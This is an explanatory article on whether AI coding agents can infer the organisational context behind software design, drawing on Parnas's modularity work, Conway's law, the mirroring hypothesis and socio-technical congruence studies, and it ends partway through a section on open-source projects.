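# Can AI coding agents infer the unstated organisational context behind good software design?

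## What organisational context is and why it matters to a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads and changes a code base through tools, over many steps, with little supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer gives the agent a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and returns a finished change. Such work is now common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that between 22% and 29% of active projects on GitHub, a large public host of code, showed traces of agents by early 2026. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) repeats Anthropic's figure that Claude Code had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own code base as of May 2026.

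Code that works can still be a poor fit for the organisation that owns it. How well it fits depends partly on who works with whom, who has power over what, and what the business expects to need next. Human engineers learn these things in meetings and over lunch. A coding agent usually has only the code, some written requests and a few documents, and it is unclear how much of the rest it can infer from them.

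### What an agent sees while it works

A working session runs as a loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex. The program that surrounds the model combines the user's request and some standing text into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user. The message may report finished work or contain a question.

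In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. All the information it gets along the way comes from the prompt or a tool.

Besides the request, Codex's opening prompt contains a description of what the agent has permission to do, any instructions from the user's settings and project files, and the current folder and command shell. For Claude Code, Anthropic lists the project's files, the terminal, the recent change history, a file of project instructions, notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions, and any outside services the user has connected. Most of this is in the repository, which stores a project's code and the history of its changes. Tickets, the short written requests and bug reports that teams keep in a tracker,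 reach the agent when someone pastes them in or connects the tracker. The same is true of the discussion in which reviewers accept or reject a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository.

The obvious place to tell an agent about the organisation is a context file, which holds instructions and project facts that the agent reads before it works. More than 60,000 open-source projects use one common format, AGENTS.md, whose sample file contains installation commands and style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons. *Agent READMEs* (2025) sorted the contents of 332 context files by hand. Instructions on testing appeared in 75.9% of them, implementation details in 70.8% and architecture in 68.1%. Only 5.4% had anything on the planning, organisation or management of the project. Those files came from public repositories, and a company's internal files may well contain more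 of this information. Ghimire and Damian report from earlier studies that context files rarely describe how a system should evolve, and that 74% of the directives to agents in a census of popular repositories came without a reason.

Other context normally never reaches the agent. Peng and Wang (2025), in *Code Digital Twin*, point to unrecorded meetings, informal talk among colleagues and lessons from past incidents. Private messages, budgets, hiring plans and the board's intentions are usually missing too. The change history does not fill these gaps, because a commit (one saved change) keeps the new code but, as *Lore* (2026) points out, loses the alternatives and constraints its author weighed. A company can connect its chat archive to an agent, but it is unlikely to share its files on a sale it has not announced.

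A human newcomer fills these gaps by asking people. Codex and Claude Code can also ask their user questions, so it is not literally true that "the model has no way to ask", as one agent builder complained in an interview with Lyu and colleagues. But the user may not know the answer either, and the colleague who does is usually not in the session.

### Two designs that pass the same tests

Software design means dividing a system into parts, called modules, and deciding what each module can rely on in the others. Two modules have a technical dependency when changing one may require changing the other, and much of the skill in design lies in deciding which modules should depend on which.

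*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gives the classic demonstration, using a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. Parnas divides it into modules in two ways. The first follows the processing steps, with separate modules for reading the input, making the shifts, sorting them and printing them. The second gives each module a design decision to hide from the others. For instance, only one module contains the method of storing lines, and the others call its functions to get characters.

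Both versions work. Parnas then goes through five decisions that someone might later want to change, and traces which modules each change would touch.

| Decision that changes | Modules to change if the division follows processing steps | Modules to change if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage only |
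| Packing characters four to a machine word | Every module | Line storage only |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of storing them | Shifting, sorting and printing | Shifting only |
| Sorting everything at once instead of on demand | Sorting and printing | Sorting only |

The two designs differ in how much work later changes take, which no test of the program's output can detect. Parnas remarks that the two systems could even be identical once assembled into runnable form.

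The hidden-decision version is therefore probably better for most purposes, but that judgement depends on predicting what will change. If only the input format ever changes, the two designs are equally easy to change, and the hidden-decision version may run more slowly unless programmers build it with special care. Whether the lines will outgrow the computer's memory depends on how large the customers' jobs become, which is a fact about the business.

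Economists can express this with the theory of real options, where an option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) used the theory to value Parnas's two designs in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, and their results agreed with his conclusions. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* explains that a modular design gives its owner the option to swap one part for a better one without disturbing the others. This option is worth little to an owner who will never want to use it.

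Owners do act on business considerations when making design decisions, sometimes badly. In *A value-oriented theory of modularity in design*, Cai and Sullivan describe two engineers at a small company that depended on selling a stream of enhancements to one large customer. The engineers wanted to restructure the software because they believed they could then deliver features faster. Management refused, fearing that this would interrupt the enhancements and the revenue they brought in. Cai and Sullivan suspect that the refusal cost the company a good deal, but this is an anecdote told from the engineers' side, and nobody in it had figures to settle the matter. The disagreement was about cash flow and a customer's patience, neither of which appears in source code.

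### Teams, politics and future business pressure

Organisational context means facts about an organisation's teams, power relations and plans that affect which design is best for it. The name of the chief executive, for example, is a fact about the organisation, but it belongs to the context only if some design choice depends on it.

The theory of software design has from early on included facts about teams, such as who works on which part, who talks to whom, and who has the skill or time to maintain a piece of code. Parnas calls a module a "responsibility assignment", so a boundary in the code is also a boundary between people's jobs. The first benefit he expects from modules is that separate groups can work with little need for communication.

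Politics here means who has power over decisions, such as who must approve a change, whose budget pays for it, and which director can turn down another department's request. Peng and Wang give the example of retiring a shared interface that several teams' programs use. Changing the code may be easier than getting every affected group to agree. They argued in October 2025, without experimental evidence, that language models have little visibility into such dynamics. Newer models read code better, but that doesn't help them learn about a negotiation that left no written record.

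Future business pressure covers the needs and problems the owner expects, such as a new market, an expiring contract, a law that takes effect in the spring, or the possible sale of a division. Some of these expectations will turn out to be wrong, but they still matter to the design because it has to be chosen before anyone knows which ones.

Two other kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse with organisational context. Domain knowledge covers the software's subject matter, such as how invoices work. Coding conventions cover how a team writes its code, such as how it chooses names. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, likewise separates what a domain expert knows from the opinions of the people a project affects.

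A rough test of whether something is organisational context is whether it would change if another company bought the code. The teams, directors and plans would be new, while domain knowledge, such as how invoices work, and conventions, such as how the code names things, would stay the same. An agent is fairly well placed to learn the domain, because people have written at length about invoicing, and the conventions, because every file in the repository shows them. It has no comparable material on a particular company's directors.

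The categories are not always easy to separate. Ghimire and Damian quote a rule from a context file, "the GUI must not import cmk/base", which forbids the graphical interface's code from using the code in that folder. The rule looks like a convention, and the reason for it may be purely technical, or the folder may belong to another team that wants to stay free to change it. An agent can obey the rule without knowing the reason, but it needs the reason when a task comes up that the rule's author did not foresee. Shaw likewise argues that when judging whether software is fit for its purpose, knowing its structure matters much less than knowing why somebody chose it.

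### The address modules, an invented example

A hypothetical online retailer has two nearly identical modules that check customers' addresses. The billing system uses one before sending an invoice, and the shipping system uses the other before sending a parcel. Both modules drop a zero at the start of a postcode, so 02134 becomes 2134 and the check fails. A coding agent gets a ticket to fix this bug in both.

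The agent finds the two copies and could apply the textbook remedy, which is to merge them into one shared module, fix the bug there, and have billing and shipping both call it. The engineering case for this is sound as far as it goes, because with two copies every correction has to be made twice, and sooner or later somebody will correct one and forget the other. After the merge, all tests pass and the code base is shorter, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would probably approve.

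But the teams keep the modules separate on purpose. The billing team reports to one director and the shipping team to another, so a change to shared code needs agreement from both sides. The company may also sell the shipping division next year. If it does, someone will have to split a merged module under a deadline while the buyer asks who owns which parts. Nothing in the repository records the reporting lines or the possible sale.

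Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on the missing facts. Suppose that the modules will need n more fixes before the sale would happen, that a merged module saves s hours on each fix, and that agreement between the two sides costs k hours each time. Let p be the chance of a sale and c the hours it would take to separate the code again. Leaving aside the work of merging, the merge pays only if

n × (s − k) > p × c.

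With ten fixes, three hours saved and one hour lost on each, the left side comes to 20 hours. If separation would take 200 hours, the merge is worthwhile only when the chance of a sale is below 10%. An agent could estimate n and s fairly well from the change history. Perhaps four or five people know p, and none of them writes tickets.

If the sale falls through and one director takes over both departments, merging becomes the better design, even though the code hasn't changed.

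Such a mistake is awkward because it produces no warning. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agent that lacked some undocumented knowledge, finished its task "with full confidence" and submitted well-formed code that failed every test. The tests exposed that gap, but nothing fails in the address case, and someone else has to deal with the consequences a year later.

A cautious agent might fix the bug in both copies and leave the structure alone, which is all the ticket requires. That would be right in this company, but in one where the second copy was an accident that nobody cleaned up, it would leave unnecessary duplication in place.

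The question about coding agents and organisations therefore has three parts. The first is how much good design depends on facts of this kind. If cases like the address modules are rare, an agent loses little by ignoring them. The second is how much an agent can infer from traces, meaning anything the organisation's activity leaves behind that an agent can read, such as code, change history or review comments. If different people always edit two modules, that may suggest two teams, but a sale still under discussion may leave no trace. The third is what an agent should do about the facts it cannot infer when it has a ticket to complete.

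## The mirroring hypothesis: how closely software follows the organisation that builds it

The retailer's two address modules split along the same line as the teams that own them. If software usually splits this way, an agent could learn something about a company's teams from the code alone. Programmers call this pattern Conway's law. Conway (1968), a programmer, argued in the magazine article *How Do Committees Invent?* that organisations which design systems can only produce "copies of the communication structures of these organizations".

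### Conway's argument

Conway starts with a diagram of a finished system, in which each part is a dot and a line joins any two parts that exchange something. A group of people designed each part. If a line joins two parts, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on an interface, meaning the terms on which the parts connect. If there is no line, they had nothing to negotiate. Replacing each part with the group that designed it therefore turns the diagram of the system into a diagram of the organisation.

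If a different group designed each part, the two diagrams are identical. If one group designed several parts, those parts map to a single dot in the organisation's diagram. Mathematicians call this kind of structure-preserving map a homomorphism.

Conway also argues that dividing staff into groups limits which designs an organisation can pursue. Most jobs allow many workable designs, but a manager has to divide the staff early, with only a rough idea of the design. The groups then cannot effectively pursue any design that needs communication between people who have no channel for it. The effect should be stronger in large organisations. Eight people form 28 possible pairs and 80 people form 3,160, so a large organisation has to restrict who talks to whom if anyone is to get work done.

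The evidence in the article is anecdotal. A research company assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler (a compiler translates a programming language into machine instructions). The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. In another example, two military services ordered to develop a common weapon system produced what Conway calls a copy of their organisation chart.

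Conway admits in a note that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. Today a programmer can build on a stranger's published module by reading its documentation, without ever talking to them. People also talk about many things that never become an interface. We therefore need evidence to tell whether the law holds, and how often.

### Laying the organisation over the code

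*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) states the hypothesis as a testable claim that ties between people correspond to the technical dependencies in their work. A tie can be regular communication, a shared workplace or a common employer.

Their example has three tasks. Task 2 depends on Task 1, and Task 3 stands alone. A grid called the technical dependency matrix has a row and a column for each task, and a mark in row 2, column 1 records the dependency. Alice then takes Task 1, Bob takes Task 2 and Carol takes Task 3. Another grid, the organisational ties matrix, has the three people along its diagonal and a mark wherever two of them have a tie. The hypothesis predicts that the marks in both grids will fall in the same cells. Laid on top of each other, they look like this:

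| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Alice | | |
| Task 2 | Dependency, and a tie between Alice and Bob | Bob | |
| Task 3 | | | Carol |

If Alice shared an office with Carol and never spoke to Bob, the marks would fall in different cells, and the case would count against the hypothesis.

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save scarce human attention. If Bob keeps running into problems whose solution depends on what Alice decides, the two have to talk and need some way to settle disagreements. This takes time and thought, so it makes sense to have ties only where there are dependencies. Nobody has to plan this, because people tend to build ties where problems keep coming up and let the others lapse. A simple system doesn't need mirroring, since people can easily understand all of it.

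Merging the retailer's two address modules would create a dependency between two groups that the ties matrix shows are barely connected. Because of that mismatch, each later fix would take hours longer while the two groups agreed on it.

### What 142 studies found

To see how common mirroring is, Colfer and Baldwin searched 19 journals, followed up references and added studies they already knew, up to mid-2015. They kept 142 studies with observations of both the technical dependencies and the organisational ties. These comprised 68 descriptive studies of whether the two correspond and 74 normative studies of whether mirrored organisations perform better. They then judged how far each descriptive study supported the hypothesis.

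| Setting of the descriptive studies | Number | Strong support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries and firms | 50 | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

The 70% is a share of studies, not the chance that a given boundary in a company's code matches a boundary between teams. Many of the studies are about cars, computer chips or aircraft rather than software. Four studies of firms found no mirroring, and three of those were about software, although Colfer and Baldwin report that most of the software firms in their sample were mirrored.

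Most of the open collaborative projects were open-source software, which anyone may read and try to improve. The evidence for mirroring in these projects is even weaker than it appears in the table, because four of the five supporting studies found that open-source code is modular and fairly easy to understand, and only one found that dependencies went together with communication.

Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to digital tools. Volunteers can form a group around a problem, work on it intensively for a short time and disperse. In FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, developers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day. A small core of regular contributors often works across the whole system. Developers can also coordinate without talking, by reading the current code, submitting a change and seeing what happens. This resembles the way ants coordinate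 through scent trails, which biologists call stigmergy.

Companies can work the same way, and Colfer and Baldwin expected the practice to spread. If it has, the 70% figure may be too high for a software company in 2026.

### The mirroring trap and deliberate exceptions

The normative studies are mixed on whether an organisation should mirror its product. Among the 64 studies of firms and industries, 21 found mirrored organisations doing well and 10 found unmirrored ones doing badly, but 13 found unmirrored organisations doing well and 6 found mirrored ones doing badly.

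Five of those six failures are cases of what Colfer and Baldwin call the mirroring trap. An organisation whose structure closely matches its current product may fail to see a better design that cuts across its teams. The classic example comes from Henderson and Clark's 1990 study of companies that made photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips. Each new generation of equipment linked the components differently, and each time the market leader lost its position. The leaders' engineers talked to one another in patterns that matched the structure of the old product.

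One remedy is partial mirroring, in which a firm divides up tasks along module boundaries but makes sure its people know about more than their own tasks. This helps because complex systems usually contain dependencies that nobody has noticed yet. Chrysler once had a supplier develop a Jeep's windscreen wipers from a written specification. The supplier misunderstood parts of it, the design failed, and the two firms began again with daily phone calls. All 20 studies of partial mirroring found that it went well, but management researchers like to study successful firms, which makes this result less impressive.

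Some organisations go further and deliberately avoid matching the product's structure to the organisation's. Toyota and other Japanese carmakers worked closely with outside suppliers on parts that depended heavily on each other, and invested in the suppliers' skills to make this possible. Conversely, a close-knit team can build a modular product, as Netscape did with its Mozilla browser after outside volunteers rejected the code as too complex. Another software team feared that the owner of some licensed code would use the licence against them, so they restructured their product to isolate that code.

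In these last two cases, an agent trying to infer teams from the code could be misled. It would find clean boundaries between modules, but those boundaries came from a business plan, and there need not have been a separate team on each side.

Customers can have a similar influence. *Breaking Mirror for the Customers* (Leo, 2022) analysed data from 173 firms that assemble computer systems for clients. Among firms that adopted a standard modular architecture, those whose customers demanded high performance or reliability moved less towards a modular organisation, which left the organisation less modular than the product.

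### Five pairs of similar programs

A more direct test is to compare programs of the same kind built by two very different organisations. *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) examines five such pairs. One program in each pair came from a loosely coupled organisation, a scattered open-source community with many volunteers. The other came from a tightly coupled one, usually a small team at a single company. If the hypothesis is right, the scattered community should produce the more modular program.

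To measure modularity, they traced which source files call functions in which other files and worked out how far a change could spread. Their example has six files. File A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. A change to F may therefore force a change in E, then C, then A, so it can affect four of the six files, counting F itself. A change to A can affect only A, because no other file calls it. Adding up these counts for all six files gives 15 out of a possible 36, or about 42%. This percentage, called the propagation cost, is the average share of files that a change to one randomly chosen file might affect.

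| Type of program | Loosely coupled organisation | Propagation cost | Tightly coupled organisation | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system, closer in size | Linux | 7.2% | XNU (Apple) | 24.8% |
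| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

In every comparison, the loosely coupled organisation had the more modular program, and MacCormack and colleagues put the largest difference at a factor of six. If the type of organisation made no difference, the loosely coupled one would have the more modular program in all five pairs by chance only once in 32 times. The number of direct calls doesn't explain the gap either. Gnumeric's files call each other slightly more densely than StarCalc's do, but changes in Gnumeric can spread less than half as far.

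Gnumeric stands out among the open-source programs, so the researchers checked who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and four people about 70%. In the Apache web server, another open-source project, the top four contributors made less than a quarter of the changes, and its propagation cost was below 1%. A small group wrote most of Gnumeric, which fits the hypothesis, but the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the odd result.

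Five pairs is a small sample, and the researchers matched the programs by type and size without checking that they did the same things. The cause of the difference is also unclear. Developers who rarely meet may create fewer connections between their modules, or open-source founders may choose a modular design because volunteers couldn't otherwise contribute. Volunteers may also be more likely to join projects that were modular from the start, in which case the design shaped the organisation.

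The result need not conflict with the finding that most studies of open projects show no mirroring. The matched pairs compare a whole program with the general character of the organisation behind it. Most of the studies without mirroring examined the inside of a project, where people's work or ties did not follow the module boundaries. A scattered community can write modular code while its members move freely between the modules. This is discouraging for an agent trying to work out who owns the shipping code, because the module boundaries may not show it.

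### What an agent can guess about teams from code

Suppose an agent opens the retailer's repository and sees that the billing code and the shipping code barely depend on each other. It could reasonably guess that a different team builds each, but there are several reasons not to be confident in that guess.

A team can own more than one module. Even if each module belongs to exactly one team, four modules can be divided among teams in 15 ways, from one team owning all four to a separate team for each. All 15 are consistent with Conway's argument. A dependency between two modules may mean that two teams talked, or that one team wrote both.

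The teams may also no longer exist, since a company can reorganise in a week and its code may last for decades. MacCormack and colleagues observe that software products rarely disappear, because each version becomes the base for the next. They suggest that Linux, twenty years after Linus Torvalds released the first version, probably owed much more to its "organizational heritage" than to his early choices. The two address modules might date from a time when billing and shipping were separate companies.

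The hypothesis leaves open the direction of cause. In Conway's version, communication between teams shapes the code. James Thompson, an organisation theorist who reached much the same idea independently in 1967, thought that firms should group people according to the dependencies in their work. Colfer and Baldwin accept that influence can run both ways. An agent that only needs to guess who the teams are can ignore this question, because a correlation is equally useful in either direction. The question matters when the agent considers moving a boundary. If teams adapt to code, managers may eventually put one team in charge of a merged address module, but if code adapts to teams, the module will cause friction until somebody splits it again.

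An agent also cannot determine the type of organisation from a code base's propagation cost alone. Gnumeric, a volunteer project, has a propagation cost of 23.6%, slightly higher than the 22.6% of Solaris, which came from a large company. The differences between organisation types appeared when programs of the same type were compared, and a company's internal billing system has no open-source equivalent to compare it with.

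Some guesses about the organisation are still reasonable. If files depend heavily on one another, the people who wrote them probably worked closely together or were the same people. If two areas of code meet only through a narrow, well-documented interface, somebody probably wanted to be able to change them separately, and a common reason is that different teams work on them. These guesses are safer for recent code than for old code, and safer in a conventional company than in an open-source project. Names in the change history can strengthen them by showing whether the same people work on both sides of a boundary.

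That is probably enough to help an agent decide who should review a change. It is a poor basis for merging or splitting modules, because it doesn't show which director controls the budget or whether the shipping division is for sale.

### Whether coding agents weaken mirroring

If mirroring exists because human attention is scarce, it might fade once agents write most of the code. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*. They claim that modules and the division of labour mainly serve human working memory, which holds about seven items at a time. A language model can take in up to millions of tokens (word fragments) at once, so in their view hiding parts of the system from it only deprives it of information.

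Wang and colleagues are especially critical of agent teams that copy a human hierarchy. In ChatDev, for example, agents play the executives, programmers and testers of a software company. When the programmer agent hands its work to the tester agent, it has to condense what it has worked out into a few paragraphs. If the manager agent misreads a vague request, no other agent knows enough of the company's history to object. Wang and colleagues would rather have agents coordinate through signals in the repository itself, much as the open-source volunteers do.

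This argument is conceptual and its examples are invented. Wang and colleagues concede that module boundaries also limit unintended interactions and help with verification, that human-like roles make it clearer who is accountable, and that a larger context window does not replace long-term memory. In 1972, Parnas compared two designs partly by how many modules a later change would touch, and an agent has to make those changes too.

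*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) gives some support to the criticism of hierarchies. In its simulation, agents arranged as pipelines, hierarchies or committees did poorly when the overhead of passing work along outweighed what the team gained from it. A shared memory was more than twice as efficient as the best of the human-like arrangements. These results depend on the overhead built into the simulation.

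But experiments with working agents suggest that they have coordination costs of their own. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, divide a programming project among agents so as to minimise

W + α × C,

where W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence, C is the total strength of the dependencies that cross from one agent to another, and α sets how much those crossings count. With one agent, C is zero but everything waits in a queue. With an agent for every file, the queue is short but the agents constantly need information from each other. The best division usually keeps closely connected files with the same agent, which is also what mirroring would recommend for people.

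In their experiments, published in June 2026, this method raised the average share of tests passed on ten small projects to 68.1%, from 56.8% when working through the files one after another. It was also 1.81 times as fast and 28% cheaper. On 18 larger projects it was 2.10 times as fast and 35% cheaper, whereas a system that assigned work file by file gained less speed and raised the cost by 60%. The benefit was greatest where the code had the most dependencies.

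Communication among agents also seems to follow the work. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages and file use of agent teams in 1,902 runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all the agents talked to each other when each held a piece of one specification, but the communication network was sparse when each owned a step in a chain. Naming one agent as coordinator did not make it a centre of communication. The tasks were small and artificial, and agents in the main runs could access the hidden tests, although the finding about coordinators held up when the researchers repeated key runs without the tests.

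One failure in that study would be familiar to human teams. Eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation and had to agree whether to round the amounts at every step or once at the end. The rounding rule fell between two agents' steps, and neither agent was responsible for it. The agents discussed it in all ten runs but never agreed, and every run failed.

So the reason for mirroring still applies when agents write the code, at least with the models of mid-2026, but the code may mirror a different structure. *The Specification Gap* (2026) applies Conway's law to a team of agents by treating the agents as the organisation and their shared specification as its communication. If one developer's agents write both the billing code and the shipping code, the boundary between the two may reflect how that developer divided the work and have little to do with the company's departments.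 Later agents would then learn less about human teams from the code than the older studies suggest.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) turns this possibility into a hypothesis called the augmented Conway effect. It holds that knowing which agents receive which tasks, and which agents rely on the same information, helps explain the structure of software beyond what human communication explains. Nobody has tested this. To do so, researchers would map human communication, agent delegation, shared information and software dependencies onto the same set of modules. They could then check whether the agent-related maps improve predictions of outcomes such as rework and conflicts between changes, after accounting for human communication.

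Besides scarce attention, independent checking and authority are reasons to keep work apart. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system of seven agents with different access to information, in which one agent writes and others independently check the result. Wang and Liu point to authority, because agents can multiply the code a company produces but people still have to accept the risk of using it. In their example, changing the meaning of an order's status needs separate approval from the people responsible for orders and the people responsible for payments, however quickly the agents finish.

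## Socio-technical congruence: what happens when coordination does not match dependencies

Most studies of mirroring test whether ties between people follow the dependencies in their work. Another line of research is about what happens to the software when they don't. This matters to an agent that is about to merge two modules, because the merge could create dependencies between strangers. The more bugs and delays missing coordination causes, the more harm such a merge could do, and the more the agent needs to consider the teams as well as the code.

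Researchers measure this mismatch with socio-technical congruence, the share of coordination requirements that people meet by actually coordinating. Two people have a coordination requirement when the parts they change depend on each other.

### Computing congruence from a change history

*Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) starts with two matrices built from a project's records. The task assignment matrix, TA, has a row for each developer and a column for each file, with a 1 wherever that developer changed that file. The task dependency matrix, TD, has a row and a column for each file, and each cell gives the number of times two files changed in the same piece of work, such as a bug fix.

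They count joint changes rather than function calls because joint changes predicted coordination needs better in their earlier work. Two files can depend on each other without either calling the other, for instance if both assume that a postcode has five digits.

The coordination requirements, CR, are then

CR = TA × TD × transpose(TA),

where the transpose is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped. For any two developers, the multiplication pairs each file that one of them changed with each file that the other changed, and adds up how often those pairs of files changed together. If the total is above zero, the two have a coordination requirement.

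A further grid, CA, records actual coordination. It has a row and a column for each developer, and a cell is non-zero if there is evidence that the two coordinate, such as membership of the same team or an exchange of messages. Congruence is

(cells that are non-zero in both CR and CA) ÷ (cells that are non-zero in CR).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each own one file. Ana's and Ben's files have changed together four times, Ben's and Cho's twice, and Ana's and Cho's never. Each person has edited only their own file, so CR has the same counts as TD. The diagonal can be ignored because it only pairs each person with themselves.

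| CR | Ana | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | – | 2 |
| Cho | 0 | 2 | – |

Each pair appears twice, so there are four non-zero cells. Only Ana and Ben share a team, which accounts for two of those cells, so congruence is 2/4, or 1/2. The requirement between Ben and Cho is unmatched.

Now suppose Ana fixes a bug in Ben's file. Her row in TA gains a second 1, and because Ben's file has changed with Cho's twice, the CR cell for Ana and Cho goes from 0 to 2. CR then has six non-zero cells, of which CA still matches two, so congruence drops to 1/3 even though nobody has changed teams or stopped talking.

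The formula is crude in some ways. It treats a pair of files that changed together once the same as a pair that changed together fifty times, and it ignores conversations between people whose files don't depend on each other. It also gives one figure for the whole group. In *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, Wagstrom and Herbsleb note that developers may not understand how their own communication affects the team's figure, and propose two versions for individuals. In the original example, the team's figure is 1/2, but it is more useful to know that Ana has met her only requirement, Ben has met one of two, and Cho has met none.

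### Failures and delays at two companies

Cataldo and Herbsleb applied the measure to two companies. One was fairly young and building a new data storage product. The other made embedded software for cars and had a mature product and strict procedures.

| | Data storage company | Car software company |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 114, in 8 teams | 380, in 37 teams |
| Sites | 3, in North America | 8, in Europe and India |
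| Period covered | 39 months | 65 months |
| Size of the code | About 5 million lines | About 7 million lines |
| Lowest and highest structural congruence | 0.156 and 0.421 | 0.009 and 0.891 |
| Estimated fall in failure probability from lowest to highest | 18.6% | 7.6% |

Under structural congruence, two people count as coordinating if they belong to the same formal team. A file counted as failed if someone had to change it to fix a defect found after release. The car company had very few such defects, since a defect in a sold car can mean a recall, so the researchers used defects from integration and system testing for that company.

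The percentages are relative, so a file with a 50% chance of failure at the storage company's lowest congruence would have a chance of about 41% at its highest. The estimates control for the size of the file, the average size of changes to it, how many files it tends to change with, how closely those files are linked to one another, and how many people the best-connected developer who worked on it needed to coordinate with.

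This effect is modest compared with that of the code's own structure. When Cataldo and Herbsleb did the same calculation for how closely a file's neighbours were linked to one another, the estimated probability of failure fell by 71.6% at the storage company and 90.4% at the car company.

For the storage company, the researchers could also measure conversation, using comments on each work request and chat logs. Three people who didn't know the research questions read the logs to find out who had discussed what. Files had fewer failures when the developers who needed to coordinate did so in comments or chat, even after accounting for whether they shared a team. Working at the same site was associated with fewer failures only at the car company.

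At both companies, requests with higher congruence also took less time. The researchers measured how many days each request was assigned to somebody, and controlled for the size of the change, the teams' workload, whether the work spanned several sites, and the developers' experience with the files and with each other. Each kind of congruence had a small effect compared with experience and geographic spread. Together, the kinds of congruence were the second most important factor in shortening the work at the storage company and the third at the car company, behind experience.

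### Needs that change from month to month

Coordination requirements change from month to month, which makes it hard for a company to organise its teams around them. At the storage company, an average engineer had 27.2 requirements in a month, 2.9 of them new since the month before. At the car company, the average was 25.8, of which 5.3, or about a fifth, were new. In a few months at each company, more than 30% were new.

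Many of the new coordination requirements crossed team boundaries. Of these, 18.2% at the storage company and 15.1% at the car company were between people whose work had not been interdependent for at least three months. The peaks are hard to predict. Around the storage company's peaks, tasks touched an average of 3.1 components, compared with 1.78 otherwise, because developers were building core features that affected several components. Cataldo and Herbsleb found no explanation for the peaks at the car company.

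Structural congruence fell over the life of both projects. At the storage company, where the records are better, dependencies spread across teams while the teams' membership changed little. Only 3% of staff left each year, and fewer than 1% moved between groups.

Some developers made up for this informally. At the storage company, 18 people made half of all changes. Their work needed more and more coordination across teams, and they became good at talking to the right people in chat and in the request tracker. The other developers used the same tools but never reached high congruence in them. So an agent given a company's organisation chart would still miss much of the coordination that kept this kind of project going.

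### Builds that succeeded in silence

Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011) found much more mixed results at IBM. *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?* examined a project with 151 developers at seven sites and measured whether each build succeeded, meaning whether the latest changes could be assembled into a working program. They expected high congruence to make success more likely, but this held only for certain types of build. In some situations, higher congruence was associated with more failures.

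*The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model* (Kwan, 2011), a doctoral dissertation, covers 191 of the builds in detail. Roughly speaking, two developers needed to coordinate if they had changed the same file for a build, and they counted as coordinating if both had commented on the same work item. By this measure, the average build had a congruence of only 0.33. Higher congruence was associated with more success in continuous builds, which mostly contain one site's changes, but with less success in the only 14 integration builds, which combine the latest work from every site.

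Surprisingly, builds succeeded more often at the two extremes of congruence than in between. Of the 32 builds in which nobody who needed to coordinate had done so in the comments, 30 (94%) succeeded. Of the 28 in which everybody had, 26 (93%) succeeded. Only 57% of the remaining 131 builds did.

This pattern probably has more to do with size than with coordination. A build with two authors has only one pair of people, so its congruence can only be 0 or 1, and small builds tend to be easy. Kwan found that builds with more authors were less likely to succeed, with an estimated chance of success below 10% for those with more than 30.

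Successful builds also had larger gaps between the communication their dependencies required and the communication that took place. Kwan suggests that developers comment most when something is going wrong, so a difficult build attracts a long discussion and still fails, while an easy one needs none.

Developers could also know what their colleagues were doing without exchanging comments. Their software notified them when a colleague changed something relevant, and the modular design may have reduced the need to talk. They talked by telephone, by instant message and in person, but Kwan could not link these conversations to particular builds. Although the team customarily copied the substance of private conversations into the comments, two-thirds of the requirements in an average build still appeared unmatched.

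### Twenty-five open-source projects

*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test and reports the most negative result. It covers 25 large open-source projects, most of them over many years. The researchers divided each project's history into three-month periods and looked for two patterns: two developers changing the same file, and two developers changing different files that depended on each other. In each case, they checked whether the two had also exchanged emails or comments on an issue.

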